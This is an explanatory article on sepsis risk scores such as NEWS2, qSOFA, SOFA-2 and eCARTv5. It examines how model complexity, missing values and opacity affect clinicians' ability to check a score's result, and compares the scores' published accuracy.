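# Complexity and Interpretability in Clinical Risk Scores: Why a More Complicated Sepsis Score Can Be Harder for Clinicians to Check

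## Sepsis scores and what it means to check one

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill quickly, and even experienced clinicians find it hard to diagnose, so hospitals use risk scores to pick out patients who may have it. A risk score is a number computed from patient data that ranks or estimates the chance of an outcome. Some sepsis scores are short tables of points that a nurse can add up by hand. Others are computer models that combine many measurements and display only a result. Either way, a clinician who is warned that a patient is at high risk has to decide whether to act. How the clinician can test the warning depends a good deal on the kind of score that produced it.

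### A condition without a test

A task force of 19 specialists wrote the definition of sepsis in current use. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines it as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". The word "dysregulated" separates sepsis from a healthy reaction to infection, which can also include fever and a fast pulse. In sepsis, the reaction itself has gone wrong and organs are failing.

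Nobody can measure a dysregulated response directly, as the task force admitted, and sepsis has no gold-standard test. Singer and colleagues therefore proposed identifying sepsis by suspected or documented infection plus a sudden rise of at least 2 points on an organ-failure scale called SOFA (described below). About 10% of hospital patients with suspected infection and a SOFA score of at least 2 died. Infection is also hard to confirm. Clinicians seldom have laboratory confirmation when they start treatment, and even once the tests are complete, cultures are positive in only 30% to 40% of cases.

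Researchers testing a score must still decide which patients had sepsis, and they use different criteria, so a clinician may never find out whether a particular alarm was right. Yu, Shivakumar and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of early warning scores for sepsis early identification and prediction*, used records from a St. Louis hospital and counted patients as septic if they had abnormal vital signs and staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics within a set interval. Of the 1,496 patients who met these criteria, only 243 had a sepsis diagnosis code at discharge. Another 1,993 patients had the code without meeting the criteria. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NEWS, SIRS and qSOFA criteria for predicting sepsis*, relied on the treating doctors' diagnosis instead. Kovach, Fletcher and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative prognostic accuracy of sepsis scores for hospital mortality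 in adults*, chose to compare how well scores predict death rather than how well they identify sepsis, partly because sepsis has no gold standard.

Clinicians also have little time to check a sepsis score. Sepsis is the main cause of death from infection, especially when clinicians recognise and treat it late. In *Managing suspected sepsis*, NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, tells hospitals to give high-risk patients broad-spectrum intravenous antibiotics within one hour of calculating the score. A check that takes an afternoon would be too late for these patients. For low-risk patients, clinicians can consider delaying antibiotics for up to six hours while they look for a more specific diagnosis.

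### The scores themselves

The oldest of the common scores, SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome), dates from a 1991 consensus conference. A patient meets it with any two of these:

- temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- heart rate above 90 beats a minute
- more than 20 breaths a minute, or a carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood below 32 mmHg
- white blood cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per cubic millimetre, or more than 10% immature cells

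For two decades, sepsis was defined as infection plus SIRS. Singer and colleagues unanimously rejected this use of SIRS. Many hospital patients meet the SIRS criteria without developing an infection, and in Australia and New Zealand, one in eight intensive-care patients with infection and new organ failure did not meet them.

Their task force proposed qSOFA ("quick SOFA"), a bedside score that statisticians derived from hospital records and that needs no blood test. It gives one point each for a breathing rate of 22 or more, a systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) of 100 mmHg or less, and altered mental state. Patients with suspected infection who score 2 or more are considered likely to do badly. The task force meant the score to prompt further investigation, and warned that a score below 2 should never delay care.

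NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, is longer. It measures how acutely ill a patient is from any cause, and the health service in England also uses it for suspected sepsis. The Royal College of Physicians, in *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), printed the whole score on one chart, which comes to this:

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
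| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | ≤8 or ≥25 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | ≥96 | 94–95 | 92–93 | ≤91 |
| Breathing air or extra oxygen | Air | – | Oxygen | – |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | ≤90 or ≥220 |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50 or 91–110 | 111–130 | ≤40 or ≥131 |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused, or not fully awake |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0 or 38.1–39.0 | ≥39.1 | ≤35.0 |

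A separate oxygen scale covers patients with a form of respiratory failure, usually from chronic lung disease, in which too much oxygen is dangerous. Their target saturation is 88–92%, which adds no points. Lower readings add 1 point at 86–87%, 2 at 84–85% and 3 at 83% or less. Higher readings add points only if the patient is on extra oxygen, with 1 point for 93–94%, 2 for 95–96% and 3 for 97% or more.

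The College's companion chart, *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), sets a total of 5 as the key threshold for an urgent response and puts totals of 7 or more in the highest band. NICE's *Evaluating risk* uses the same cut-offs for sepsis. In someone with suspected or confirmed infection, it treats 7 or more as high risk, 5 or 6 as moderate, 1 to 4 as low and 0 as very low.

An invented patient with a suspected infection has a breathing rate of 22 breaths a minute, an oxygen saturation of 95% on room air, a systolic pressure of 105 mmHg and a pulse of 115, and is fully alert with a temperature of 38.4°C. In that order, NEWS2 gives 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 7, which is high risk. The patient also meets SIRS on temperature, pulse and breathing, even without a white cell count. But qSOFA gives only 1 point, for breathing, because the blood pressure is 5 mmHg too high to count. Anyone with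 the scoring tables can see exactly where the scores disagree.

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which is used to define sepsis, grades six organ systems from 0 to 4, for a total of up to 24. Several of the grades require laboratory tests. For the lungs, staff compare the oxygen pressure in arterial blood with the share of oxygen in the air the patient is breathing. The other grades are based on platelet count (clotting), bilirubin (liver), blood pressure and the drugs that support it (circulation), the Glasgow Coma Scale (brain), and creatinine or urine output (kidneys).

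*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presents the first revision of SOFA in about 30 years. SOFA-2 keeps the six organ systems and the 0-to-4 grades, adds newer drugs and life-support devices, and changes several cut-offs. It ranks intensive-care patients by their risk of dying about as well as the old version did. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* (2026) notes that external tests have since produced similar results.

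The two versions can still give the same patient different scores. In a large American database, Ranzani and colleagues found that 49% of patients had the same total on both, while 40% scored lower on SOFA-2 and 11% higher. For a patient with a suspected infection whose only abnormality is a lung ratio of 290 mmHg, the original SOFA gives 2 points and SOFA-2 gives 1. If the two-point rule for sepsis carried over unchanged, this patient would have sepsis on the old scale but not on the new one. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, expect the change to disrupt research that relies on the Sepsis-3 definition and advise calculating both versions for a while. The original validation of SOFA-2 did not look specifically at sepsis patients, which *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* (2026) set out to do.

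### From points to probabilities

Each input to a score is called a feature. A feature can be a direct measurement, such as the pulse, or a value derived from measurements, such as the highest pulse in the last six hours. SIRS, qSOFA, NEWS2 and SOFA are all point scores, which means the user looks up small whole numbers in a published table and adds them. SIRS and qSOFA give one point per item.

The usual next step up is logistic regression, a statistical method that turns features into a probability:

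p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ))

Here p is the estimated chance of sepsis, each x is a feature, and each b is a weight. A computer chooses the weights so that the probabilities fit the outcomes of past patients as closely as possible. The part inside the brackets is a sum, much as in a point score, but the weights are awkward decimals and a feature can count in proportion to its value. NEWS2 gives 2 points for a pulse of 111 or 130, while in a logistic regression the two can add different amounts.

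How would anyone know whether such a score is any good? Suppose a hospital tries one on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. These counts are invented:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the score flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 40 of 230, or about 17%. People often confuse the two, but they can differ widely. The score correctly clears 80% of the patients without sepsis, but there are so many of these patients that the 190 it wrongly flags far outnumber the 40 true cases. If half of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, a score with the same error rates would have a PPV of 80%.

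Results from real wards are closer to those in the table. Yu and colleagues found that a NEWS2 threshold of 5 caught 76% of sepsis cases with a PPV of 8%, or about one true case in twelve flags. Sepsis patients made up 3.3% of their sample, partly because the researchers drew about 30 patients without sepsis for each one with it. A different ratio would have produced a different PPV.

AUROC, the measure researchers quote most, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC compares patients in pairs, it does not change when the condition becomes rarer, so a score with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms.

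All of these figures tend to overstate a score's performance when its developers compute them on the patients they used to build it. External validation means testing the score on patients from other places or times. For SOFA-2, Ranzani and colleagues used four groups of patients for development and another six, with 1.2 million patients, for the external test. Testing on a second dataset is not external validation if the score is refitted to that dataset. Wang and colleagues refitted the NEWS measurements as a logistic regression on 12,799 Chinese emergency patients, which raised the AUROC for sepsis from 0.74 to 0.76. They again saw a small gain in an American database, but they had fitted new weights there. This supports refitting as a method but doesn't show how well the Chinese weights would have worked in an American hospital.

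External validation can't correct a doubtful sepsis label. Yu and colleagues included a qSOFA score of 2 or more in their criteria for sepsis, and they acknowledge that this may have biased their results, especially for qSOFA.

### Four ways to check a result

Accuracy figures describe a score across many patients. In the invented hospital, roughly five flags in six are false, but the table doesn't show whether the flag for the patient in bed 12 is one of them. To find out, the clinician has to examine that particular result. This can mean recomputing the score, seeing which input contributed most to it, spotting a wrong or missing input, or judging what the score leaves out. People tend to call all of these "transparency", but they are different tasks that need different information.

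Recomputing a score is the most mechanical way to check it. Anyone with the NEWS2 chart can confirm that the patient described earlier scores 7, and so catch an addition error or a software fault. But they need to use the same readings as the software. Yu and colleagues calculated every score from the latest readings and again from the most abnormal readings of the previous 24 hours, and the second version was more accurate. A nurse who adds up the current readings could easily get a lower total than software that uses the most abnormal ones, even though both totals are correct. A correct total also doesn't establish that the patient has an infection.

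Seeing which input drove the result matters because it can change the treatment. Suppose a patient totals 5 or 6 on NEWS2, with 3 of those points from a single measurement. NICE asks the clinician to work out the likely cause of the 3 points, which would be impossible if the score gave only a total. If the cause is the current infection, the patient moves up to high risk and gets antibiotics on the one-hour schedule. If it is something else, such as a pre-existing condition, the patient stays at moderate risk. The cause can also be harmless, since some people normally have low blood pressure, as the Royal College of Physicians notes in its full report, *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017).

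A clinician can easily catch a wrong input that is visible, for example by counting a pulse of 115 at the wrist when the screen shows 155. Missing inputs are harder to catch because software often treats them as normal. Kovach and colleagues added no points for a missing item, and in their hospital 77% of patients had no lung measurement for SOFA and 36% had no bilirubin measurement. A lung score of zero could therefore mean healthy lungs or no test. Yu and colleagues had no usable record of mental state and assumed it was normal for everyone. New confusion is worth 3 points on NEWS2, so a newly confused patient with 4 points from other measurements would score 7 (high risk) by hand but 4 (low risk) under that assumption.

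The last act is judging what the score leaves out, and it depends most on clinical knowledge. NEWS2 does not record whether the patient has an infection. Pain can cause fast breathing, and fluid loss, heart failure or medication can cause low blood pressure, which is one reason NICE advises clinicians to think about other diagnoses even when the total is high. The score can also understate the risk. NICE advises clinicians to consider a higher risk than the total suggests if the skin is mottled or ashen, if the skin, lips or tongue have turned blue, if a rash does not fade under pressure, or if the patient is getting worse.

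The Royal College of Physicians reports that the designers of the original NEWS considered including age and sex, which might have made a simple score "extremely complex and cumbersome in use". They left both out, so a doctor who knows this can reasonably worry more about a frail 85-year-old with a total of 4 than about a 25-year-old with the same total. If the doctor doesn't know whether a score already includes age, adjusting for it might count it twice.

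### Two kinds of opacity

A clinician needs the full formula to recompute a sepsis score, but only the input values to catch a mistyped pulse and only the list of features to judge what the score leaves out. A clinician may therefore be able to do some of these checks but not others, for two separate reasons.

Opacity from secrecy occurs when the owner of a score does not disclose its workings. The standard example in this field is the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used score with undisclosed workings. Opacity from complexity occurs when users cannot follow the workings even if the owner discloses them. Even a simple five-item point score can be kept secret, while a model with every number published can still be too complex for anyone to trace from input to output. A commercial model may well be opaque in both ways, in which case disclosure would help outside researchers more than the nurse.

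Complexity also comes in degrees. The largest model that Wang and colleagues kept was a logistic regression with 31 variables. Clinicians won't do 31 multiplications at the bedside, but because the model adds its terms together, a screen could show what each one contributed. Even SOFA-2, a point score, has rules for sedated patients, drug combinations and missing tests, and Lobo and colleagues mention that an operational manual and a calculator are on the way.

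A score is interpretable if a user can follow how the inputs produce the result without a second tool to explain it. When a model is too complex for that, developers often use a separate method to explain its output afterwards, for example by listing the most influential inputs. On a screen, this explanation can look just like a step in a calculation. "Breathing rate: 2 points" on a NEWS2 chart is part of the calculation, so if it is wrong, the total is wrong. "Breathing rate: most influential" beside a complex model's output is a description of the model produced by another program. That description can be wrong when the model is right, and it can also make a wrong output seem plausible, so a clinician who relies on it has to check the explanation as well as the model.

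## How added complexity makes a score harder to check

With a short score, a clinician can trace a surprising result back to the reading that caused it. Take another invented patient with a suspected infection, who is alert and breathing room air. The three simple scores treat the readings like this:

| Reading | NEWS2 | qSOFA | SIRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate 23 | 2 | 1 | Met |
| Oxygen saturation 94% on air | 1 | – | – |
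| Systolic pressure 104 mmHg | 1 | 0 | – |
| Pulse 112 | 2 | – | Met |
| Alert | 0 | 0 | – |
| Temperature 38.4°C | 1 | – | Met |
| Result | 7 (high risk) | 1 (below threshold) | Met, without a white cell count |

The scores differ in which readings they count and how abnormal those readings have to be. No reading here is very abnormal, but five are mildly abnormal, and together they bring NEWS2 to 7. qSOFA leaves out pulse, temperature and oxygen saturation, and the blood pressure would have to fall by another 4 mmHg to count. SIRS needs only two criteria, and its cut-offs for pulse and temperature are close to normal.

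Suppose a nurse counts the breaths again, this time over a full minute, and gets 18. NEWS2 drops to 5 and qSOFA to 0, while the patient still meets SIRS on pulse and temperature. With the new NEWS2 total, the one-hour deadline for antibiotics no longer applies. According to NICE's *Suspected sepsis*, a flowchart last updated in November 2025, a clinician should instead review the patient within an hour and can consider delaying antibiotics for up to three hours to look for a more specific diagnosis. Staff also recalculate the score every hour instead of every 30 minutes.

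The scoring table also shows how close the new total is to the next boundary. With a pulse of 110 instead of 112, the patient would score 4, which is low risk, so the pulse is also worth rechecking.

### More inputs, and inputs with a history

A score like eCARTv5 (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*) is much harder to check. Like NEWS2, it isn't specific to sepsis. It predicts whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours, using 97 features that include vital signs, laboratory results, age, the time of day and nurses' records.

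Nobody will recompute a score from 97 features by hand, and a wrong input is harder to find among so many. If each input had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a seven-input score would contain at least one error about 7% of the time, and a 97-input score about 62% of the time. Most of those errors would probably change the result very little, but a clinician can't tell which ones matter without knowing how the model uses each input.

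Some inputs also depend on earlier readings. The most important feature in eCARTv5 is the highest breathing rate of the previous 24 hours. If the nurse enters 18 as a new reading and leaves the mistaken 23 in the record, the maximum is still 23. The developers treated physiologically impossible values as missing, but 23 is possible, so that rule would not remove it. The nurse would see a breathing rate of 18 on the screen next to a score that still depends on 23. To spot the problem, the nurse would have to know that the feature is a maximum and look back through a day of readings.

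Still, there is a good reason to include a patient's earlier readings in a score. *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration* points out that NEWS2 may lose useful information because it ignores trends and fine detail. For example, a breathing rate that has risen from 14 to 23 is more worrying than one that has fallen from 30 to 23, but NEWS2 gives both patients 2 points.

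The latest breathing rate and the 24-hour maximum tend to rise and fall together, which creates a different problem. When two features are closely correlated, a regression can divide the weight between them in many ways that fit past patients almost equally well. Suppose one version of a logistic regression adds 0.10 per breath for each feature, while another adds 0.25 per breath for the latest rate and subtracts 0.05 per breath for the maximum. If both features are 23, the two versions contribute the same amount to the sum:

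- 0.10 × 23 + 0.10 × 23 = 4.6
- 0.25 × 23 − 0.05 × 23 = 4.6

Anyone reading the weights of the second version might conclude that a high maximum is a good sign. The two versions also give different results when the latest rate and the maximum differ. If the latest rate is 18 and the maximum is still 23, the first version gives 4.1 and the second gives 3.35. A clinician could do the arithmetic correctly and still misunderstand what drove the result.

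*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a medical example of a weight that can change sign. Vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without those features, vaccination can partly indicate that a patient is vulnerable.

Even a weight that reflects a real pattern can mislead. Lipton also describes a model that assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients who had asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If hospitals had used the model to decide who needed treatment, patients with asthma would have received less of the care that was keeping them alive. To catch this, a clinician has to notice that the model leaves out treatment.

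### Interactions and sums of trees

In a point score, a breathing rate of 23 adds the same number of points whatever the other readings are. Many complex models contain interactions, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A decision tree is a simple way to build one. It asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives a result at the end of each branch. The invented tree below first asks about lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises when tissues get too little oxygen, and then about breathing rate. It gives these risks of sepsis:

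| | Breathing rate below 22 | Breathing rate 22 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate 2 mmol/L or less | 5% | 6% |
| Lactate above 2 mmol/L | 12% | 30% |

Correcting the breathing rate from 23 to 18 lowers the predicted risk by 18 percentage points if the patient's lactate is 3, but by only 1 point if it is 1.5. The nurse can't tell how much the correction matters without also looking at the lactate.

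How much of the risk is attributed to breathing depends on whether the breathing rate or the lactate is raised first. A patient with a breathing rate of 23 and a lactate of 3 has a risk of 30%, which is 25 percentage points above the lowest risk in the table. Starting from the lowest risk, raising the breathing rate first adds 1 point, and raising the lactate then adds 24. In the opposite order, the lactate adds 7 points and the breathing rate adds 18. Both accounts are correct, so a display that shows a single number for breathing has to follow some convention for dividing the 25 points between the two measurements.

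With two features, a clinician can see the whole table at once. But n features have n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 7 features have 21 pairs, and 150 have 11,175 pairs and 551,300 three-way combinations. A model won't use all of these, and many that it does use will have tiny effects, but someone still has to find out which ones matter.

Interactions can be easy to check. Under NICE's flowchart, staff should manage a patient with a NEWS2 total of 5 or 6 as high risk if the patient's lactate is above 2. The patient whose total fell from 7 to 5 would therefore return to high-risk care with a lactate of 2.4. Clinicians can follow this rule because it is written in plain words and there are very few others like it.

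eCARTv5 uses gradient-boosted trees. In this method, a computer builds many small trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left, and adds up their outputs. Each question is as easy as "is the lactate above 2?", but there are a great many of them. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about rules: a very large number of simple ones is too much for a person to work through mentally. If a model had 300 trees and each asked four questions about a patient, a person answering one question a second would need 20 minutes, a third of the time NICE allows for giving antibiotics to a high-risk patient. Even then, they might find breathing rate in dozens of trees, with different cut-offs and next to different features, and still be unable to say what it had contributed overall.

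The final number can also be hard to interpret. Churpek and colleagues rescaled the model's probabilities to a score from 0 to 100 and set the moderate-risk threshold at 93. In their large retrospective test, the positive predictive value at that threshold was 9%, so a score of 93 does not mean a 93% chance of deterioration.

### Missing values and local versions

If nobody has measured the lactate, the risk score can depend on how the software fills in the missing value. In the invented tree, a patient with a breathing rate of 23 gets a risk of 6% if the software fills in a normal value, but 30% if it reuses yesterday's value of 3. A clinician who sees only the final percentage cannot tell that it is based on a guessed lactate value.

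eCARTv5 has detailed rules for this. The software normally carries forward the most recent earlier value of a feature. For lactate and blood gases it does so for only 24 hours, because these values change quickly and clinicians tend to order the tests only for patients who are already getting worse. After 24 hours, the value counts as missing. The score could therefore change overnight because a test result expired, even if the patient's condition had not changed at all. And since clinicians order lactate tests when they are worried, a model may learn to treat a missing result as a sign that nobody was worried.

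On a paper chart, a missing reading leaves an empty box. A screen could mark missing and reused values just as clearly, so this obstacle is easier to remove than most. But the gaps also vary between health systems. Churpek and colleagues found that one system had more missing breathing-rate trends than the others and another had more missing records of mental state, so staff in the two would need to look out for different gaps in the same score.

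Some developers refit the model at each hospital, as with the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model. Refitting can make a score suit local patients better, but the same readings can then produce different results at two hospitals. A doctor who has learned which alarms to doubt at one hospital may have to relearn this at the next. A hospital can also learn less about its own version from a published evaluation.

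British hospitals had a similar problem before NEWS. They used early warning scores with different measurements and weights, sometimes within the same hospital, and staff did not necessarily know how the scores differed. The Royal College of Physicians called this "potentially dangerous" and made standardisation the main principle of NEWS. Those older scores were simple enough to print on a chart, but a hospital can't do that with a refitted tree model, so its staff may not be able to see what has changed.

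### Following the whole or understanding the parts

Lipton describes three kinds of model transparency, two of which matter most to clinicians. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense by itself. A clinician needs a simulatable model to recompute a score, but decomposability helps more with seeing what drove a result or working out how much a wrong reading matters.

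NEWS2 is both simulatable and decomposable, meaning a clinician can work through the whole calculation and make sense of each part. Wang and colleagues' 31-variable logistic regression is too long to work through at the bedside, but it is still largely decomposable. Correlated variables make it less so because they make individual weights harder to interpret, as the two versions of the breathing-rate weights showed.

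Anyone can simulate the small lactate tree in seconds, and Lipton would also count its parts as understandable, since "lactate above 2" is a plain description. Some later papers apply a stricter test. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) says that the components of a decomposable model can be analysed independently. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) says that generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, mostly qualify, but notes that they leave out interactions. The lactate tree fails this stricter test because nobody can state the effect of breathing rate without mentioning lactate. The stricter test is more useful to a nurse who has just corrected one reading.

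Lipton argues that a very large linear model, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. How long a person should reasonably need to work through a model is subjective, but researchers can test what people manage in practice. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability by asking how the formula behaved when one variable changed.

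The number of features is therefore a poor measure of how hard a score is to check. If a printed table has 20 yes-or-no items, each worth a fixed number of points, a clinician who finds that one item is wrong can subtract its points without looking at the other 19 lines. A model with only five yes-or-no features that all interact can have 32 different results, one for each combination, and the effect of a single feature can take 16 different values, depending on the other four. A hospital could still print those 32 results on a card, but with ten such features the card would need 1,024 lines.

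The long table has its own drawbacks, because staff must collect 20 items, any of which could be wrong or missing. But the form of the calculation matters at least as much as its length. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, argue that even a short score becomes harder to use when staff have to combine terms such as +5 and −3. They also object to decimal weights, which need a calculator, and to deeply nested trees, which make the user track several branches at once. They prefer checklists in which every item is worth one point. This standard would rule out NEWS2, which nurses across England add up every day, so it is probably stricter than checking requires.

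### Hand scoring also fails

Defenders of complex scores can reply that people often make mistakes with simple ones. *Calculating early warning scores* (Prytherch, Smith and colleagues, 2006) compared pen and paper with a hand-held computer in a classroom. On paper, 29% of 84 scores contained a mistake or omission, and 14% would have led to the wrong clinical action. With the computer, these figures fell to 10% and 5%, and the average time fell from 68 seconds to 43.

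*Improving accuracy and efficiency of early warning scores in acute care* (2009) describes a similar test in which 26 nurses each scored ten written cases. They got 58% right on paper and 96% right with a hand-held computer. Four weeks after the computers arrived on their wards, 88% of the nurses' scores there were correct.

Ward staff often make the most scoring errors when an accurate score matters most. *'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2015) examined 16,795 sets of observations from 200 patients on a surgical ward in Oxford. Of the sets with all readings and points filled in, 17% contained a scoring error. This average understates the problem at higher scores, because most patients score zero and zeros are easy to add up. Among the sets that should have triggered an alert, 33% had no alerting score on the chart. During runs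 of at least three consecutive zero scores, staff made errors in 3% of sets, but they made errors in 55% of the first sets after such a run ended, just as the patient was becoming unstable.

Credland, Dyson and Johnson (2018) reviewed other hospital studies in *What are the patterns of compliance with Early Warning Track and Trigger* and found the same weakness. In one study, Kolic and colleagues found wrong scores for 19% of 370 patients, with significantly more errors when the total was above 7. In another, Jones and colleagues reported that accuracy rose from 81% to 100% once software did the scoring.

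These studies give hospitals good reason to let software do the adding, but much less reason to use complex models, because software can calculate NEWS2 and still show the points for each reading. The nurse then gets a reliable total and can see that a breathing rate of 23 contributed 2 of the 7 points. The studies also depended on the scores being simple. Clifton and colleagues could count the errors because they could work out the right answer from the readings on the chart.

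The reply weakens the case for recomputing totals by hand. Suppose staff get 16% of totals wrong, as they did in the complete sets on the Oxford ward, while the software makes an arithmetic error once in 1,000 patients. When the two disagree, the person is almost always wrong. Recomputing is therefore a poor way to catch occasional software errors, though it could still expose a fault that affects every patient, such as a wrong cut-off in the program. Seeing the inputs and their separate contributions is more valuable, and that depends more on decomposability than on whether anyone can do the whole sum. Experiments discussed later address whether clinicians who can see these things catch more errors.

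Even a simple score calculated by software can be wrong, for example if someone miscounts the breathing rate. NEWS2 also needs a clinician to decide which of its two oxygen scales applies, which is why Churpek and colleagues compared eCARTv5 with the original NEWS. On the scale for patients at risk from too much oxygen, a saturation of 94% on room air adds no points, so the patient who first scored 7 would score 6 and drop from high to moderate risk. A clinician who can see the separate points can notice that the software has used the wrong scale.

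Some of the errors on the Oxford charts may also have contained useful information. When staff wrongly recorded an alerting score, the next set of observations correctly triggered an alert 15% of the time, compared with 4% after a correct score below the threshold. Clifton and colleagues conclude that staff were noticing deterioration before it showed in the score. But patients close to the threshold are probably both easier to mis-score and more likely to cross it next time, which may explain the difference instead. If Clifton and colleagues are right, automatic scoring would remove some of the nurses' judgement along with the arithmetic errors. They suggest that staff concern may merit its own points in the total.

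## How much accuracy the more complex scores gain

A hospital might accept a score that is harder to check if it finds more of the patients who are getting worse or raises fewer false alarms. Only some complex scores do. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the north-eastern United States. eCARTv5, the tree model with 97 features, was clearly the best. But NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, matched or outperformed two proprietary computer scores, the Epic Deterioration Index and the Rothman Index.

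### Predicting deterioration from any cause

None of the six scores is specific to sepsis. Edelson and colleagues tested how well each one predicted death on a ward or transfer from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours. To compare alerts fairly, they matched each score's alert thresholds to those of NEWS. At the moderate threshold, each score caught about half of the deteriorations, as NEWS does at a score of 5. At the high threshold, each raised false alarms about as often as NEWS does at a score of 7.

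| Score | Type | AUROC | PPV, moderate threshold | PPV, high threshold | Median warning, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | Boosted trees | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Proprietary | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 1 hour |
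| MEWS (an older early warning score) | Points | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 5 hours |

eCART's advantage would be easy to notice on a ward. At the moderate threshold, NEWS raised an alert in 115,301 stays and eCART in 73,761, yet eCART caught only 66 fewer of the 16,693 deteriorations. Staff would have had 36% fewer patients to assess.

According to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026), the Epic Deterioration Index uses 31 inputs, including laboratory results and nursing assessments. It is a form of logistic regression, according to the magazine The Hospitalist. Its extra inputs did not make it more accurate than NEWS. The Rothman Index practically tied with NEWS on AUROC and was slightly ahead at three of the seven hospital campuses. At the alert thresholds, NEWS gave fewer false alarms and earlier warnings.

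There are reasons to be careful with this ranking. At least one researcher is affiliated with AgileMD, which obtained US regulatory clearance for eCART. The researchers also calculated eCART and the point scores afterwards from stored records, while the two proprietary scores had run live. Clinicians could see the live scores, and if they acted on a warning and prevented a deterioration, the warning would count as a false alarm. This is less of a worry because the results were similar at campuses with and without mobile alerts.

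Churpek and colleagues found a gap of almost the same size when they validated eCARTv5. Across 1.77 million admissions to 21 hospitals, the AUROC was 0.834 for eCARTv5 and 0.766 for NEWS. When they ran eCARTv5 live for another 205,946 admissions, the AUROCs were 0.828 and 0.767, so eCARTv5's AUROC fell very little when it had to use data as they arrived. This support is only partly independent because the two studies share authors and probably some patients, as both cover Connecticut hospitals in overlapping years.

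An older version of eCART, based on logistic regression, reached 0.775 in the same validation, barely better than NEWS. In the published results for the largest of the three health systems, the older version appears to beat eCARTv5 by 0.812 to 0.807, although according to the text eCARTv5 was the best score in every hospital. The older version's figures for two of the systems may have been swapped by mistake, since exchanging them would fit the live results much better.

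Edelson and colleagues attribute eCARTv5's strong performance to its trees, which can handle interactions and missing values, and to its inputs. Two of the most important inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic pressure of the previous 24 hours, which none of the other five scores use. A point score could use them too, and simple scores did become more accurate when Yu and colleagues used the past day's most abnormal readings. Some of eCART's lead over NEWS may therefore come from using the previous day's readings, which a hospital could do without the trees.

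A Danish comparison suggests that a lead in AUROC can also make little practical difference. The preprint *Complex models, marginal benefits* covers 2.16 million admissions to 15 hospitals and uses death within 24 hours as the outcome. A boosted-tree model with vital signs, laboratory results and medical history had an AUROC of 0.932, against 0.902 for NEWS. The researchers also calculated each score's net benefit, which gives credit for true alarms and subtracts a penalty for false ones:

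net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the predicted risk at which a clinician would act. A clinician who would act on a 10% risk accepts up to nine false alarms for each true one. Among 1,000 patients in the invented hospital described earlier, the score flagged 40 with sepsis and 190 without it. Its net benefit at the 10% threshold is 40 − 190/9, or about 19 correct identifications per 1,000 patients.

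In Denmark, the tree model's largest advantage over NEWS was 1.8 correct identifications per 10,000 patients. That is a small number, but death within 24 hours is rare. If 20 in 10,000 patients died, a gain of 1.8 would be 9% of the deaths.

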